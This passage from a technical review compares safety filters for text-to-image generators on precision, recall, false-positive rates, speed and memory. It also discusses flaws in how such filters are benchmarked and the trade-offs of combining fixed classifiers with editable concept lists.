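Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw and several alternatives on 5,000 CoPro prompts, with 1,000 each for safe, sexual, hateful, violent and shocking content. The filters had to name the right category for each prompt. Precision and recall in this table are averages over the five categories, and the last column is calculated from the recall on safe prompts.

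| Method | Precision | Recall | Safe prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 82.0% | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama Guard | 84.3% | 84.2% | 16.9% |
| Class-RAG | 84.8% | 84.8% | 15.7% |
| CaseLaw | 90.0% | 89.9% | 11.8% |

The two methods with an editable library came first, and CaseLaw's lead of about five points is too large for chance to explain.

The lead may be overstated. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, both a fine-tuned model and Class-RAG had perfect scores on CoPro, but in the test by Lu and colleagues, a fine-tuned model with 35 billion parameters wrongly flagged 18% of the safe prompts. Naming the category is harder than answering yes or no, but deciding that a prompt is safe is much the same task in both tests. Either Lu and colleagues drew a harder sample or the models they compared against were weaker than they could have been.

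The 5,000 prompts also came from a validation set, and Lu and colleagues say they used validation data to set the threshold of each stored case. If they used the same prompts for both purposes, CaseLaw had an advantage. Llama Guard was at a disadvantage because its categories had to be translated into CoPro's, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on the translation.

### Accuracy and cost side by side

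The letters in this table mark three separate tests. Accuracy and false positives are comparable only between rows with the same letter. An asterisk marks a figure from another paper, measured on different hardware or with a different version of the filter.

| Test | Filter | Type | Accuracy | False positive rate | Added time | Memory or size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | NSFW-T | Fixed | Recall 71.6% | 15.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
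| A | OpenAI's moderation service | Fixed | Recall 30.0% | 0.2% | Not reported | Runs at OpenAI |
| A | Latent Guard | Adjustable | Recall 37.3% | 3.8% | 0.001 s* | 13 MB* |
| B | Fine-tuned model | Fixed | 82.0% correct | 18.0% | Not reported | 35 billion parameters |
| B | Llama Guard | Fixed | 84.2% correct | 16.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| B | Class-RAG | Adjustable | 84.8% correct | 15.7% | Not reported | 8 billion parameters* |
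| B | CaseLaw | Adjustable | 89.9% correct | 11.8% | Not reported | 8-billion-parameter encoder plus NoteCap |
| C | NSFW Detector | Fixed | Recall 85.2% | Not measured | 0.096 s | Not reported |
| C | Azure's image filter | Fixed | Recall 88.3% | Not measured | 0.211 s | Runs at Microsoft |
| C | SafeVision | Adjustable | Recall 96.9% | Not measured | 0.065 s | 8 billion parameters |

Test A is by Kim and colleagues, test B is the CoPro comparison, and test C is the set of sexual images that Xu and colleagues used.

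Adjustable filters can be fast. Latent Guard's check is very quick, and SafeVision answers faster than several much smaller classifiers because it uses a modified tokenizer and software that speeds up language models. SafeVision's time rises to 0.313 seconds when it is also asked for an explanation. GPT-4o, a general model, took 5 seconds in the same test.

The kinds of adjustable filter differ most in memory use. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes just to hold its weights at the usual precision, more than a thousand times what Latent Guard's check uses. That may not matter to a service that already runs a large image model, but it probably would to someone running a generator on a home computer.

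### What distorts these comparisons

The most common problem is how thresholds are set. Liu and colleagues tuned them separately on each outside dataset, which makes every method with a threshold look better than it is. Kim and colleagues instead left Latent Guard at its default threshold and tested it on prompts unlike those it was trained on. An operator who spent an afternoon calibrating the threshold on real traffic would get different figures from both.

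Synthetic prompts are also a problem. Mixtral generated the prompts in CoPro, and GPT-4o edited all of the risky prompts that Zhang and colleagues collected so that each states its risk clearly, which makes them easier for keyword and concept lists to catch. The 11-point gap on I2P suggests what happens with the vaguer prompts that people type.

Many papers also use automatic judges to decide whether a generated image is unsafe. A popular choice is to run NudeNet with Q16, a classifier for morally negative images, and count an image as unsafe if either flags it. Liu and colleagues used this pair to show that Latent Guard makes generation safer, but the pair's F1 on *UnsafeBench* was only 0.665. The choice of judge can change the result considerably. With Kim and colleagues' other image classifier as judge, the share of images that stayed unsafe under Safe Latent Diffusion was 77% to 85% instead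 of 61% to 66%.

Human labels are better, but annotators still disagree. Agreement among UnsafeBench's annotators was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A filter can lose points on such a test just because its policy differs from that of most annotators.

Much of the evidence comes from old image models, which often fail to draw what a risky prompt describes. Without a filter, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a risky image for 79% of Zhang and colleagues' prompts, and Stable Diffusion 3 did so for 92%. For prompts about illegal trade, the share rose from 53% to 92%. A risky prompt that the filter misses is therefore more likely to produce a risky image on a newer model, so results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 overstate how safe prompt filters are now.

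### Combining a fixed classifier with an adjustable layer

An operator can combine different kinds of filter. Zhang and colleagues used four together on Stable Diffusion 1.4: their keyword list, NSFW-T and two image classifiers. The table shows the share of prompts that still produced a risky image.

| Kind of risk | No filter | Keyword list | NSFW-T | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% | 2.3% |
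| Theft and robbery | 72.7% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Other illegal activity | 64.1% | 27.9% | 27.9% | 11.3% |
| Average of 14 kinds | 79.0% | 11.9% | 24.7% | 8.9% |

(Zhang and colleagues print an average of 17.0% for NSFW-T, but their own figures for the 14 kinds average 24.7%. The other averages are right.)

Combining the filters helped most where they missed different prompts. For other illegal activity, the list and the classifier each let through the same amount, but combining them with the image classifiers cut that amount by more than half. For logos, a category the classifier had never learned, the editable list provided all the protection. An adjustable layer is most useful for adding categories like this.

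Blocking everything that any filter flags also combines the filters' false alarms, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure. Figures from Kim and colleagues imply that running Latent Guard and OpenAI's moderation service together would give a false positive rate of 3.8% to 4.0% and a recall of 37% to 67%, depending on how much the items they flag overlap. Combining Latent Guard with NSFW-T would give a false positive rate of 16% to 19%. Adding a fixed filter to a concept list therefore keeps false alarms low only if the fixed filter raises few of its own.

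Some developers accept the extra false alarms. *MONET* (2026), an open collection of training images, removed every picture that any of three classifiers flagged, a total of 1.19 million images, or about 1% of the pool. Losing a harmless picture from 120 million matters little, but a user will notice when a harmless request is blocked.

*InGuard* describes a closer combination of trained classifiers and an editable list. This combination interfered with far fewer harmless requests than outside filters did, probably in part because its thresholds were more lenient.

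A second filter of this kind cannot unblock an image, so a nursing course would need to run the filters in sequence. NudeNet would flag nudity, and SafeVision would then apply the written exception for medical teaching to the flagged images. At the speeds Xu and colleagues measured, SafeVision would take 87 hours to judge a million images with explanations. If NudeNet went first and flagged 6% of them, the two filters together would take about 15 hours. But SafeVision would never check the images that NudeNet missed, and NudeNet had the lowest score of the three older filters on AI-generated sexual images.
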